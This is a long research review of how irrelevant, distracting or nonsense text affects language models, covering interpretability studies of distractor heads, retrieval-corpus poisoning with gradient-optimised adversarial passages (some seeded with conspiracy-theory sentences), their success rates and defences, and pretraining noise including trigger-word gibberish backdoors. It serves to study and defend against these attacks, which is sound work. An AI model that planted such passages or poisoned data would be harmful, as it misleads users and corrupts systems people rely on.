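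Unrelated filler did no harm in the secret-code task either, where Gemma scored 100% with up to 400 filler sentences. Ghaffari and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that length should matter eventually. If the scores of $N$ distractors were independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest would be roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average. That is 2.8σ for fifty distractors and 4.3σ for ten thousand, so the lead over the average that the relevant token needs grows only slowly as the text gets longer. In Llama-3-8B, the average maximum was between 93% and 97% of this prediction for 20 to 100 distractor sentences, even though the scores weren't normally distributed.

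How much a model attends to a word is weak evidence of how that word affects the answer. Lee and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, simple sums with a misleading sentence added, such as one about the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model attended much more to the added sentence when it went on to answer wrongly. But a model may attend to a sentence while rejecting it, and a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may return to the sentence as a result.

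### Attribution and patching

Two methods get closer to causes. *Direct logit attribution* relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum of everything the layers have written. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the logit of token $t$ is the dot product of the finished residual stream with a vector $u_t$ for that token. The logit is therefore also a sum, and the part that comes directly from head $h$, which wrote the vector $o_h$, is

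$$\text{DLA}_h(t) = o_h \cdot u_t$$

This calculation takes little compute, but it misses indirect effects. A later layer may turn a head's output into support for "Berlin", or may cancel it.

*Activation patching* changes the computation and observes the result. Researchers run the model on two prompts, save a vector from one run, and insert it at the same place in the other. They often report the effect as a fraction:

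$$\rho = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{original}}{\text{donor} - \text{original}}$$

Suppose the log-probability of the right answer is −1 without a distractor and −3 with it, and inserting one vector from the run without the distractor into the run with it raises the log-probability to −1.5. Then $\rho = 1.5/2 = 0.75$, so replacing that vector reverses three quarters of the drop the distractor caused. *Ablation* is a cruder intervention that sets a head's output to zero.

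### Words that gain by being mentioned

Niu and colleagues found that a word becomes more likely as an answer just because it has appeared in the prompt. They call this *contextual entrainment*. It happened whether the prompt contained related facts, unrelated facts, or even a single random word such as "Promotion". These words often became 10 to 100 times more likely, but most were still unlikely because their probabilities had usually started between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000.

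They then searched Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, for a small set whose removal would best separate the correct word from the distracting one. For questions about capital cities, they found 36. A distracting sentence normally raised the distracting word from an average rank of 1,757 among possible next words to 38. With the 36 heads removed, the word reached only 1,290. The correct answer ranked first with or without the distracting sentence, so this test measures a bias toward the distracting word rather than wrong answers.

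Niu and colleagues found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each type of fact and concluded that the heads were specific to the type. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, partly disagree. They studied 19 types of fact in the same model, using prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". A single set of 80 heads chosen on a mixture of all the types worked about as well as sets chosen for each type separately. Heads that rarely turned up in the separate searches had almost no effect. Heads chosen for one type still worked best on that type, so the model seems to have a shared group of heads with some additions for each type of fact.

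### Why "Berlin" loses support

Entrainment explains how a word in the prompt gets a higher logit, but not why the right answer's logit falls. Kukreja and colleagues addressed that question in November 2026. Their figures for the Germany sentence follow.

| Text placed before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
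| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

If the other logits stayed the same, a change of −1.1 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third of their original value, and −2.3 would cut them to a tenth. The longer remark about computers was almost as harmful as the false statement about Munich.

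However, the other logits change too, and only differences between logits affect the answer. Kukreja and colleagues also report averages over many facts, for irrelevant sentences of about 12 tokens and irrelevant paragraphs of about 100. The "lead" in this table is the right answer's logit minus its strongest competitor's.

| Model | Sentence: logit | Sentence: lead | Paragraph: logit | Paragraph: lead |
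|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama and Mistral, an irrelevant sentence lowered the strongest competitor's logit nearly as much as the right answer's, so most of the drop in the right answer's logit did not affect which answer ranked first. In Qwen, the sentence helped. The paragraphs did real harm in all five models.

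Kukreja and colleagues call the route from the irrelevant words to the answer the *intrusion pathway*. It begins with the MLP layers, which add associated facts at the positions of both "Germany" and "Computers", since nothing at that stage separates relevant words from irrelevant ones. The facts added at "Germany" remain almost unchanged when the remark about computers comes first, so the model has not lost its information about Germany.

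Some heads then copy words from the prefix to the last position, where the model will predict the answer. To check that these heads copy the word itself, Kukreja and colleagues swapped in the content of a different word while holding the attention shares fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the new word. But this copying doesn't seem to make "Berlin" less likely. When they stopped eight such heads from attending to the irrelevant prefix, the right answer's logit changed by about 0.01 or less in four of the five models.

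Other heads, in the middle layers, specialise in picking up answers from helpful context. They gave unrelated filler only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer in a suitable sentence. Even so, the prefix had disrupted something in the middle layers. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the network, at the last position, with the output from a run without the prefix. Excluding Qwen, this restored between 41% and 90% of the lost logit.

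The same replacement also removed between 45% and 87% of the benefit of a helpful prefix in those four models. Some loss was inevitable because the replacement outputs come from a run in which the model was given only the question, so they contain nothing from the prefix, whether it was about computers or gave the answer. A useful repair has to reduce the effect of irrelevant prefixes while preserving more of the benefit of helpful ones.

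### Intrusion heads

To find a smaller target, Kukreja and colleagues scored every head by combining two measurements. One is the share of attention $a_h$ that the head gives to the irrelevant prefix. The other is how much its direct support for the right answer $g$ falls when the prefix is present:

$$\text{score}(h) = \text{average of } a_h \times \max\big(0,\ \text{DLA}_h^{\text{clean}}(g) - \text{DLA}_h^{\text{distracted}}(g)\big)$$

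If a head gives 30% of its attention to the prefix and its support for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its score is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Heads with high scores are called *intrusion heads*. Most are in the last third of the network, including 17 of the 20 highest-scoring heads in Llama.

These heads mostly give "Berlin" less support, rather than turning the word "Computers" into a signal against it. In GPT-2 XL, where the effect was largest, their direct support for the right answer fell by 2.95. Content from the prefix accounted for only 0.04 of that, and nearly all the rest was a weaker contribution from the question. The heads had moved a quarter of their attention to the prefix, some of it from the question, so the softmax arithmetic explains at least part of the loss. It explains less in Llama and Mistral, where the attention that moved to the prefix came almost entirely from the marker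 at the start of the text. In those models, the biggest loss was in what the heads drew from the last position, which had presumably changed before they read from it.

Attribution alone can't show that these heads matter, so Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top twenty with outputs from a clean run. After an irrelevant sentence, this restored 93% of the lost logit in GPT-2 XL and 58% in Pythia, but only 24% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. Replacing the outputs of twenty random heads restored less than 5% in each case. The intrusion heads therefore cause some of the loss, but a fairly small part of it in Llama and Mistral, the two more capable models.

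These heads also differ from the ones behind entrainment. None of the top twenty in Llama is among the 36 that Niu and colleagues published. We would expect an overlap of less than one by chance, so this result alone is weak evidence, but the overlap stays close to chance even among the top 150.

### Masking about ten heads

A practical repair can't rely on a clean run, because anyone who could run the model without the distractor would simply use that answer. Kukreja and colleagues instead stopped about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context from the last position. They left out heads that the model uses to retrieve answers from helpful text. If $P_h$ is what a head draws from the context and $U_h$ is what it draws from everywhere else, the mask changes its output from $P_h + U_h$ to

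$$\frac{U_h}{1 - a_h}$$

because the softmax hands the blocked attention to the remaining positions. For a head that had given 20% of its attention to the context, everything else grows by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25. So the mask removes the distractor's contribution and strengthens the question's at the same time.

The researchers chose the heads using simple facts, then tried the same heads on four harder tests. Two consist of arithmetic problems with irrelevant material. The other two, HotpotQA and PubMedQA, consist of questions about passages, with unhelpful passages added. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to distractors was recovered.

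| Test | About ten heads masked | Vector from a clean run inserted |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic) | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic) | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 97.6% |

In one of the better cases, eight extra passages cut Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%.

The 97.6% result is less informative than it seems. In Llama, Kukreja and colleagues inserted the clean vector at layer 30 of 32 each time the model produced a token. By that layer, the model has nearly finished choosing the token, so the patch mostly supplies the choice the model would have made without the distractors, and we would expect the answers to improve.

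The 57% is more interesting, but the results behind it vary widely. With four extra passages instead of eight, the mask did not help Llama on HotpotQA and lowered Qwen's accuracy from 50% to 46%. On PubMedQA, the accuracies in the appendix give an average recovery of 45%, not 63%, which would lower the overall figure to about 52%.

It is also unclear why the mask works as well as it does. On the simple facts used to choose the heads, masking ten heads raised the right answer's logit in Llama by about 0.01, though an irrelevant sentence had lowered it by 1.45. Small changes may add up when a model writes a long solution, but Kukreja and colleagues didn't test this.

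Someone must also specify which part of the prompt to mask, because the method can't determine what is relevant. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and a helpful one, masking all of it in twenty intrusion heads made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

### Four stages of a word problem

Unlike "Computers are useful," which has nothing to do with Germany's capital, the remark about five small kiwis suggests a subtraction. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for the point at which such a clause misleads a model. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers.

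They propose that the model solves a word problem in four stages. In one of their examples, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each.

| Stage | Complete by layer | What the model has for Janet's eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | Some amount produced, two amounts used, the rest sold at a price |
| Operation planning | 36 | $(x - y - z) \times u$ |
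| Operand binding | 40 | $(16 - 3 - 4) \times 2$ |
| Computation | 80 | 18 |

Some of the evidence comes from *probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in the model's vectors. Qu and Gomes probed the position just before the answer, with the model answering directly without writing out steps. Before layer 22, a probe could detect with up to 78% accuracy whether words like "Janet" and "ducks" were in the problem, but at layer 22 its accuracy fell to 53%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy rose from chance to 77% at layer 40 for a probe detecting the numbers in the problem, and reached 93% by the last layer for one detecting the final answer. Qu and Gomes tested each probe on types of problem not seen in its training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a particular story.

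Qu and Gomes found the same layers in a separate analysis, which measured how similar the model's vectors were for different problems. At layers 22 and 36, the vectors for problems with different outlines became less alike, while those for versions of the same problem with different numbers did not. At layer 40, the vectors for those versions became less alike too, which makes sense if the numbers arrive there.

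Probes can't detect a plan, because the same calculation can be written in many equivalent ways and there is no way to know which one the model uses. Qu and Gomes therefore used patching to study the planning stage. They paired each problem with a version of the same length that needed one more operation, and copied the vectors for the whole question from one run into the other. The patch had its full effect before layer 22 ($\rho = 1.00$), but the effect had dropped to 0.21 by layer 36. After that point, changing the question's vectors made little difference, because later computation had already drawn the necessary information from them. When the two versions differed only in their numbers, the patch still had an effect of 0.62 at layer 39, which fell to 0.26 at layer 40. The model evidently determines which operations to perform a few layers before it fills in the numbers.

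### Where the irrelevant clause does its damage

Since Mirzadeh and colleagues' No-Op questions were not public, Qu and Gomes had to rebuild them. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each problem template, and the researchers picked by hand one that seemed plausible but didn't affect the answer. They also wrote control clauses that contained the same numbers in a neutral description. The No-Op clauses cut the model's accuracy from 95.0% to 78.0%, and the neutral ones to 89.8%.

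They then took problems that the model solved with the neutral clause but not with the No-Op clause, and patched the question's vectors from the neutral run into the No-Op run. Patching at layers up to 22 fixed the answer completely, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect ($\rho = 0.10$). This matches the pattern for problems that differ in their operations, and the effect fades too early for the mistake to be in filling in the numbers, so Qu and Gomes conclude that the No-Op clause corrupts the model's plan.

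To find the heads involved, the researchers located the sentence in the model's working where it first used the irrelevant number. They applied direct logit attribution to the first word of that sentence, counting only each head's contribution from the No-Op clause. Between layers 23 and 36, 163 heads raised that word's logit and 134 lowered it. The table shows what happened when the researchers ablated these heads on problems the model had solved, and when they doubled the heads' output on No-Op problems it had failed.

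| Heads changed | Still correct after ablation | Failures corrected by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 134 pushing against the distractor | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 163 pushing towards it | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| All 297 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Random heads from other layers | 0.98 | 0.19 |

Doubling the heads that push against the distractor corrected about half of the failures. That is impressive for such a blunt change, but it is fairer to measure it from 0.19 than from zero, because disturbing a model at random also corrects some wrong answers. Doubling the heads that push *towards* the distractor helped as well. Qu and Gomes explain that attribution covers only what a head writes directly about one word, whereas doubling changes everything the head does throughout the solution. This explanation is sensible, but it also means that the labels "towards" and "against" don't describe what these heads do overall.

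The effect was much smaller in other models. In Gemma-2-9B, doubling the two sets of heads corrected 31% and 37% of the failures, against 22% for random heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the figures were 26% and 24%, against 21%. Qu and Gomes don't report whether doubling the heads makes the model fail problems it would otherwise solve, which anyone using it as a repair would need to know.

The ablation results show that layers 23 to 36 matter for arithmetic, but not that these 297 heads matter more than the other heads in those layers, because the random heads used for comparison all came from elsewhere in the model. More than a quarter of the heads in layers 23 to 36 passed the threshold for inclusion, so the set is not a small circuit.

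The best evidence that the band deals with planning is the kind of mistake the model made after ablation. Two people classified samples of failed solutions without knowing which heads were off. They agreed that 91% were planning errors when the 297 heads were off, compared with 10% when random heads were off. One problem asked how long a fog bank takes to cover a 42-mile city if it needs 398 minutes for every three miles. With random heads off, the model planned correctly but made an arithmetic error, answering 5,570 instead of 5,572. With the planning heads off, it worked out the time per mile and then answered 398.

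A corrupted plan can still have more than one cause. Qu and Gomes chose clauses that were "plausible enough to function as a distractor" and didn't test them on people. Their experiment shows where the plan goes wrong, but not whether the model failed to screen out a number or misjudged why it was there.

### How far the two accounts fit together

Both accounts describe limited damage in a model that has processed most of the text correctly. Kukreja and colleagues found the facts about Germany intact, and Qu and Gomes found the normal sequence of stages in a model that No-Op clauses could mislead. In both, attention heads carry much of the damage, and changing a minority of heads undoes some of it. (Whether an orderly sequence of stages amounts to understanding is a separate question.)

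The two groups place the damage at different depths, however. Llama-3.1-8B's intrusion heads are mostly in the last third of the network, while Llama-3.3-70B's plan is fixed less than halfway through. The type of distracting text may explain the difference. An irrelevant sentence suggests no answer and mainly weakens support for the right one, whereas a No-Op clause suggests a wrong operation, which the model can adopt early. But Kukreja and colleagues' mask also helped on arithmetic problems with distractors, where one would expect a repair in the late layers to come after the plan was fixed. The models also differ, and in Gemma and Qwen the planning stage ends about 65% of the way through. Running both analyses on one model with the same problems would show whether the two groups have found different failures or different parts of the same one.

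All of this work requires access to a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can do it only on open models. The largest models in these two studies have 70 to 72 billion parameters and date from 2024. Kukreja and colleagues tried only the clean-run repair on their largest, and looked for intrusion heads in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Neither study tested a reasoning model. The Qwen results are a reason not to assume that newer systems work the same way, since an irrelevant sentence helped Qwen2.5-7B on average and doubling the planning heads did little for Qwen-2.5-14B.

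## Unrelated and nonsense documents in search collections

Researchers put most of the distractors described so far into the model's prompt themselves. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step chooses what the model reads, so a junk document can affect the answer only if the retriever ranks it high enough to include in the results and the language model is then influenced by it. Gibberish might rank first for a question and still leave the answer unchanged.

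### How gibberish can outrank an answer

Many retrievers score a passage by the dot product of its vector $p$ with the question's vector $q$:

$$q\cdot p = \|q\|\,\|p\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\|p\|$ is the length of the passage's vector and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The angle reflects how well the passage matches the question's subject. The length is a much weaker sign of relevance, but a longer vector gets a higher score at the same angle.

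Suppose vectors have only two entries, one for theatre and one for cats. The question "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" has the vector (1, 0), and "How long do cats live?" has (0, 1).

| Passage | Vector | Dot product, *Hamlet* / cats | Cosine, *Hamlet* / cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Shakespeare's plays | (1, 0.2) | 1 / 0.2 | 0.98 / 0.20 |
| On the lifespan of cats | (0.2, 1) | 0.2 / 1 | 0.20 / 0.98 |
| Gibberish | (2, 2) | 2 / 2 | 0.71 / 0.71 |

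By dot product, the gibberish comes first for both questions. It doesn't point in quite the right direction for either, but its vector is nearly three times as long as the others. Some retrievers use the cosine alone, which ignores length, and then the right passage wins each time. The gibberish still comes second, which could be enough if the retriever returns several passages. (In a real collection, many other passages about theatre or cats would probably come in between.)

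### Passages built to match many questions

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed that this can happen on a large scale. They used the same kind of gradient-guided search that finds triggers, but looked for passages whose average dot product with a group of similar questions was high. They planted these passages, each 50 tokens long, among about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The test questions were real Google searches from the Natural Questions dataset that had not been used to create the passages. An attack on a question succeeded if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results.

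A single planted passage succeeded on 84.2% of questions against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, and 50 passages succeeded on 99.4%. Three retrievers trained on labelled pairs were misled less often, with 50 passages succeeding on 18.8% to 34.3% of questions. With 500 passages, the success rate was at least 50% for every retriever tested.

The passages also worked on subjects they weren't built for. Those built from Natural Questions succeeded on 94.1% of questions put to a collection of financial documents. But they almost never worked on a different retriever, much as AddAny's strings mostly failed on other models. They also never worked on BM25, a standard keyword search that scores weighted word matches. Passages that Zhong and colleagues optimised for BM25 itself, such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, didn't succeed on any question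 either.

The passages look like nonsense but contain some relevant words. The one for a group of basketball questions included "rookie", "bulls" and "russell". Zhong and colleagues also started each passage with a fixed sentence of conspiracy theory and optimised only the rest. Ten such passages succeeded on 59.6% of questions. These passages are more worrying than pure gibberish because the language model could repeat the conspiracy theory.

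Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, largely confirmed these results. The one big discrepancy was on a version of Contriever with further training on labelled pairs, where a single passage succeeded on 48.4% of questions, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original.

Newer retrievers are much harder to fool. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on retrievers built from large language models. The table gives success rates for 50 planted passages on Natural Questions and two other standard collections. Contriever and BGE-M3 are older designs, similar to BERT.

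| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures are for an attacker who has the retriever's weights. When Li and colleagues built passages against one retriever and planted them in another's collection, every success rate was below 1%. An attacker without the weights could first train a copy of the target, but they did not test this. GTE's zeros show only that this search failed, and a better search might find passages that work.

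### Detecting planted passages

Zhong and colleagues noticed two ways to recognise their own attack passages, one of which is the length of the passages' vectors. When they capped every passage's vector length, the attack's success rate against Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of questions for which Contriever found a right passage fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. They don't report building new passages to attack the capped retriever, as an informed attacker would.

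The other sign is that the text is improbable. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gave the planted passages much lower probabilities than ordinary ones, and the two groups hardly overlapped. Filtering out improbable text is already less reliable, however. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes nonsensical passages that are statistically closer to normal text. This makes them hard to detect by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. In preliminary results, training a retriever on such passages made attacks that use them less successful without harming ordinary searches.

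A different defence, which *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) uses for comparison, is to paraphrase each document before the search. A string that depends on its exact tokens may stop working once it is reworded.

How well a filter works also depends on the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) surveys five detection methods, one of which flags documents with rare words. Words like "bypass" and "injection" stand out in a general collection but are common in one about computer security, so a planted document containing them looks normal there. The paper mainly recommends changing the retriever instead, by combining vector search with keyword search. This fits the result that passages planted to fool Contriever never fooled BM25, though an attacker who knew about the combination could try to fool both kinds of search.

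### The "power of noise"

A planted passage in the top 20 still leaves room for up to 19 others, so the harm depends on how the language model handles the mixture. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) reported that junk could help, although one would expect it to be harmless at best.

Researchers gave four small language models questions from Natural Questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. They then added either random Wikipedia passages or passages that the retriever had ranked highly but that lacked the answer. For a question about who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, a related passage might discuss the ship without naming the earlier owner.

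With only the answer passage, Llama-2-7B was right 56.4% of the time. Adding fourteen related passages lowered this to 41.2%, but adding fourteen random ones raised it slightly, to 58.6%. In both cases the answer passage came last, next to the question. When it came first, with the random passages between it and the question, accuracy fell to 35.3%. The effect of random passages also varied between models, even when the answer passage was next to the question. With eight random passages, the most that all four models could fit in their inputs, only MPT-7B did better than with none, rising from 21.5% to 29.1%. Falcon-7B fell from 43.3% to 37.0%.

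The paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 35%, comes from a more realistic test in which the retrieved passages might not contain the answer. Llama 2 received the retriever's top four passages and answered correctly 18.7% of the time. Adding fifteen random Wikipedia passages before these raised accuracy to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or 35% of the original score. Passages from Reddit raised it to 27.9%. Even nonsense seemed to help, as accuracy rose to 26.3% with sentences made of random words.

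Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a model given very little text may concentrate its attention too narrowly. They found that adding random passages roughly tripled the entropy of the model's attention, but they didn't test whether the higher entropy caused the improvement.

### What the replication found

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original set-up, got nearly the same numbers, and then changed the set-up. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens, and to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. It did not use the format that chat models like Llama 2 learn in training. Software cut off every response after 15 tokens.

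These details affect accuracy more than the noise does. Mazuryk and colleagues used the proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and dropped both the five-token limit and the option to refuse. Llama 2's accuracy with only the answer passage rose from 60.9% to 81.3%, and with fourteen random passages added it was 78.9%. The four newer models they tested also scored 0.2 to 2.6 points lower with fourteen random passages than with none.

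Llama-3-8B is the clearest example of how the original set-up could create a false benefit from noise. Under the old prompt, it scored 14.6% with the answer passage alone and 68.7% with twelve random passages added. With only the answer passage, 73.6% of its responses contained placeholder text, such as a blank line to fill in, and adding the random passages mostly stopped this. Llama 2 had a related problem. With the chat format and the longer limit but the old instruction, adding fourteen random passages raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 68.9%, and about half of its wrong answers without them contained "NO-RES".

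So the random passages seem to have reduced the number of badly formed answers, rather than helping the model find the right one. Mazuryk and colleagues don't explain why extra text has this effect. The one exception to their result came with a second new prompt, which let the model say it was unsure. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 76.1% to 78.4% with fourteen random passages, while Llama 2's fell five points.

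They made these changes only in the test with a guaranteed answer passage next to the question. They reproduced the 35% gain with the original prompt, but didn't check whether it would persist with a better one. It might not, because Llama 2 could have improved a lot just by answering properly from the passages it already had. The retriever's top four passages contained the answer for 47.8% of the questions, but the model answered only 18.7% correctly.

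### Random passages and related ones

Two other studies seem to contradict the claim that noise helps, but they used a different kind of document. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage without the answer tempts a model to answer anyway. They gave the model the question $q$ and that passage $p$ alone, told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacked the answer, and calculated

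$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A passage scoring above 0.8 counts as a hard distractor and one below 0.2 as a weak one. One question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. According to one distractor, many people believe, "though it's not actually correct", that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer, even though it also had the right passage. The distractor scored 1.00 for Falcon and 0.04 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon picked up the film's title but missed the denial, which is an overstable reading.

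Across seven models, adding one hard distractor beside the answer passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and adding a weak one lowered it by up to 5. The hard distractors were passages that had already misled the same model in the first test, so these losses are larger than a typical unhelpful passage would cause.

Amiraz and colleagues also found that a better search can make the problem worse. Many search systems use a second model, a *reranker*, to reorder the first results. It moves relevant passages up, but the unhelpful passages that it ranks highly are more distracting than those from the first search alone. Both the first search and the reranker have already mistaken these passages for answers, so it's not surprising that the language model reading them often does too.

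The other study, *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026), tested a language model with 1.9 billion parameters whose training data is public, and concluded that "non-relevant information is harmful". The distractors were excerpts from the web pages that BM25 ranked highest among those without the answer. The result therefore agrees with what Cuconasu and colleagues found for related passages, but it is weak evidence about random ones.

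The table lists the main results, all of which use Natural Questions. The scoring and prompts differ between rows, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Study and model | Text added to the answer passage | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 14 random passages, answer nearest the question | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 14 random passages, answer farthest from it | 56.4% | 35.3% |
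| Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 14 related passages, answer nearest | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Mazuryk and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 14 random passages, answer nearest, better prompt | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Mazuryk and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | The same | 87.1% | 86.8% |
| Amiraz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 weak distractor, average of both orders | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Amiraz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 hard distractor, average of both orders | 80.6% | 73.9% |
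| Gu and colleagues, nanochat (1.9B) | 4 related excerpts, answer farthest | 49.2% | 37.8% |

Most of the conflict disappears when the rows are sorted by type of document. Related passages hurt performance in every study. Random documents have little effect when the answer is next to the question and the prompt is sensible. They improved performance mainly with prompts that made the models fail without them. The position of the answer strongly affected Llama 2's performance, but nobody has repeated that comparison with the better prompt. Random documents can still do harm on some tasks, and adding just one lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by about six points on average across NoisyBench.

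The closest evidence on planted gibberish comes from the test in which random words did not hurt Llama 2's performance. A gibberish passage may do most of its damage at the search step, by displacing a useful passage from the results.

### When no document has the answer

A search can also return only unhelpful documents for a question the model could have answered from memory. Ideally, the model would ignore them. Gu and colleagues found that a single unhelpful excerpt lowered their model's accuracy from 22.6% with no documents to 19.4%.

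The loss can be much larger, as the Russian technology company Yandex found while training a language model with 80 billion parameters. Its technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), describes adding artificial examples to teach the model to handle long inputs. In these examples, the supplied documents always contained the answer. The model's scores on standard tests of long inputs improved, but it came to rely too heavily on documents. This is another shortcut, because the examples never required the model to check whether the answer was there.

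Yandex tested a model on factual questions with and without documents that were related to the question but lacked the answer. The documents lowered its scores by 30% to 40% in relative terms. After the developers added training examples with irrelevant context, the relative drop was 10%.

Each prompt began with four solved examples. In the version with documents, each example came with documents that contained its answer, so a person might also have expected to find the fifth answer in the documents. Some of the original drop may be due to this pattern rather than a general inability to ignore irrelevant text.

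Amiraz and colleagues got a similar improvement with much less training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions, each with five passages. One version used ordinary results from a search with a reranker. Another used the most distracting passages they could find or write, and included a relevant passage half the time. The table shows accuracy on other questions from Natural Questions.

| Training passages | No passage has the answer | A passage has the answer | Overall |
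|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary search results | 19.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| Hard distractors | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% |

Training on hard distractors helped most when the model had to rely on its memory. When a passage contained the answer, the model trained on ordinary search results was 3.4 points more accurate. Ordinary results may therefore be the better training material if the search nearly always finds the answer.

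## Nonsense mixed into training data

Amiraz and colleagues trained their model on distractors paired with correct answers, so it could learn to ignore the distractors. In pretraining, the model has no such answers to learn from and has to predict the next token of whatever text its developers collected. Web crawls pick up wrongly decoded pages and abandoned sites full of garbage, and some of this gibberish gets past the filters.

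The effect of nonsense in training data depends mostly on what comes before it. A separate block of random tokens does very little harm, but if gibberish always follows one particular word, a few hundred documents can teach a model to produce gibberish whenever that word appears. Models can also learn something useful from meaningless text if the text has some structure.

### Why random noise does so little harm

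Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on web pages mixed with random tokens, which made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. With 5% noise, the loss on clean text was only 0.2% higher than without noise, and with 20% it was about 1% higher. The gap was smaller between models trained on the same amount of clean text, so part of the increase came from training on noise in place of clean text.

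Noise is easy to recognise, which explains most of this. Suppose a passage continues with "the", which has a probability of 1/20 at that point in English and 1/50,000 in random noise. That one word multiplies the odds that the passage is English by 2,500. After a few tokens a good model can be practically certain which kind of text it has, and can make different predictions for each. If no passage could belong to both kinds, and noise makes up a share $p$ of the data, the total loss is

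$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{text}} + p\,L_{\text{noise}}$$

A model with enough capacity can minimise its loss on clean text and its loss on noise separately, and its predictions for clean text will be the same as if it had never been trained on the noise.

Real models have limited capacity, so Ru and colleagues also worked out when it would pay to sacrifice some accuracy on text. Let $a = e^{-L_{\text{text}}}$ and $b = e^{-L_{\text{noise}}}$ be the typical probabilities that the model gives to the right token in text and in noise. Suppose that adapting to the noise lowers $a$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and raises $b$ by $\varepsilon/k$. The total loss falls only if

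$$\frac{p}{k\,b} > \frac{1-p}{a}$$

If 5% of the training data is noise, the model's loss on text is 2.9, and it guesses uniformly among GPT-2's 50,256 tokens on noise, then $a$ is about 0.055 and $b$ is about 0.00002. Giving up accuracy on text to do better on noise then lowers the overall loss only if $k$ is below about 145. But $k$ is large, because random tokens contain almost nothing to learn and the trade gains very little on noise.

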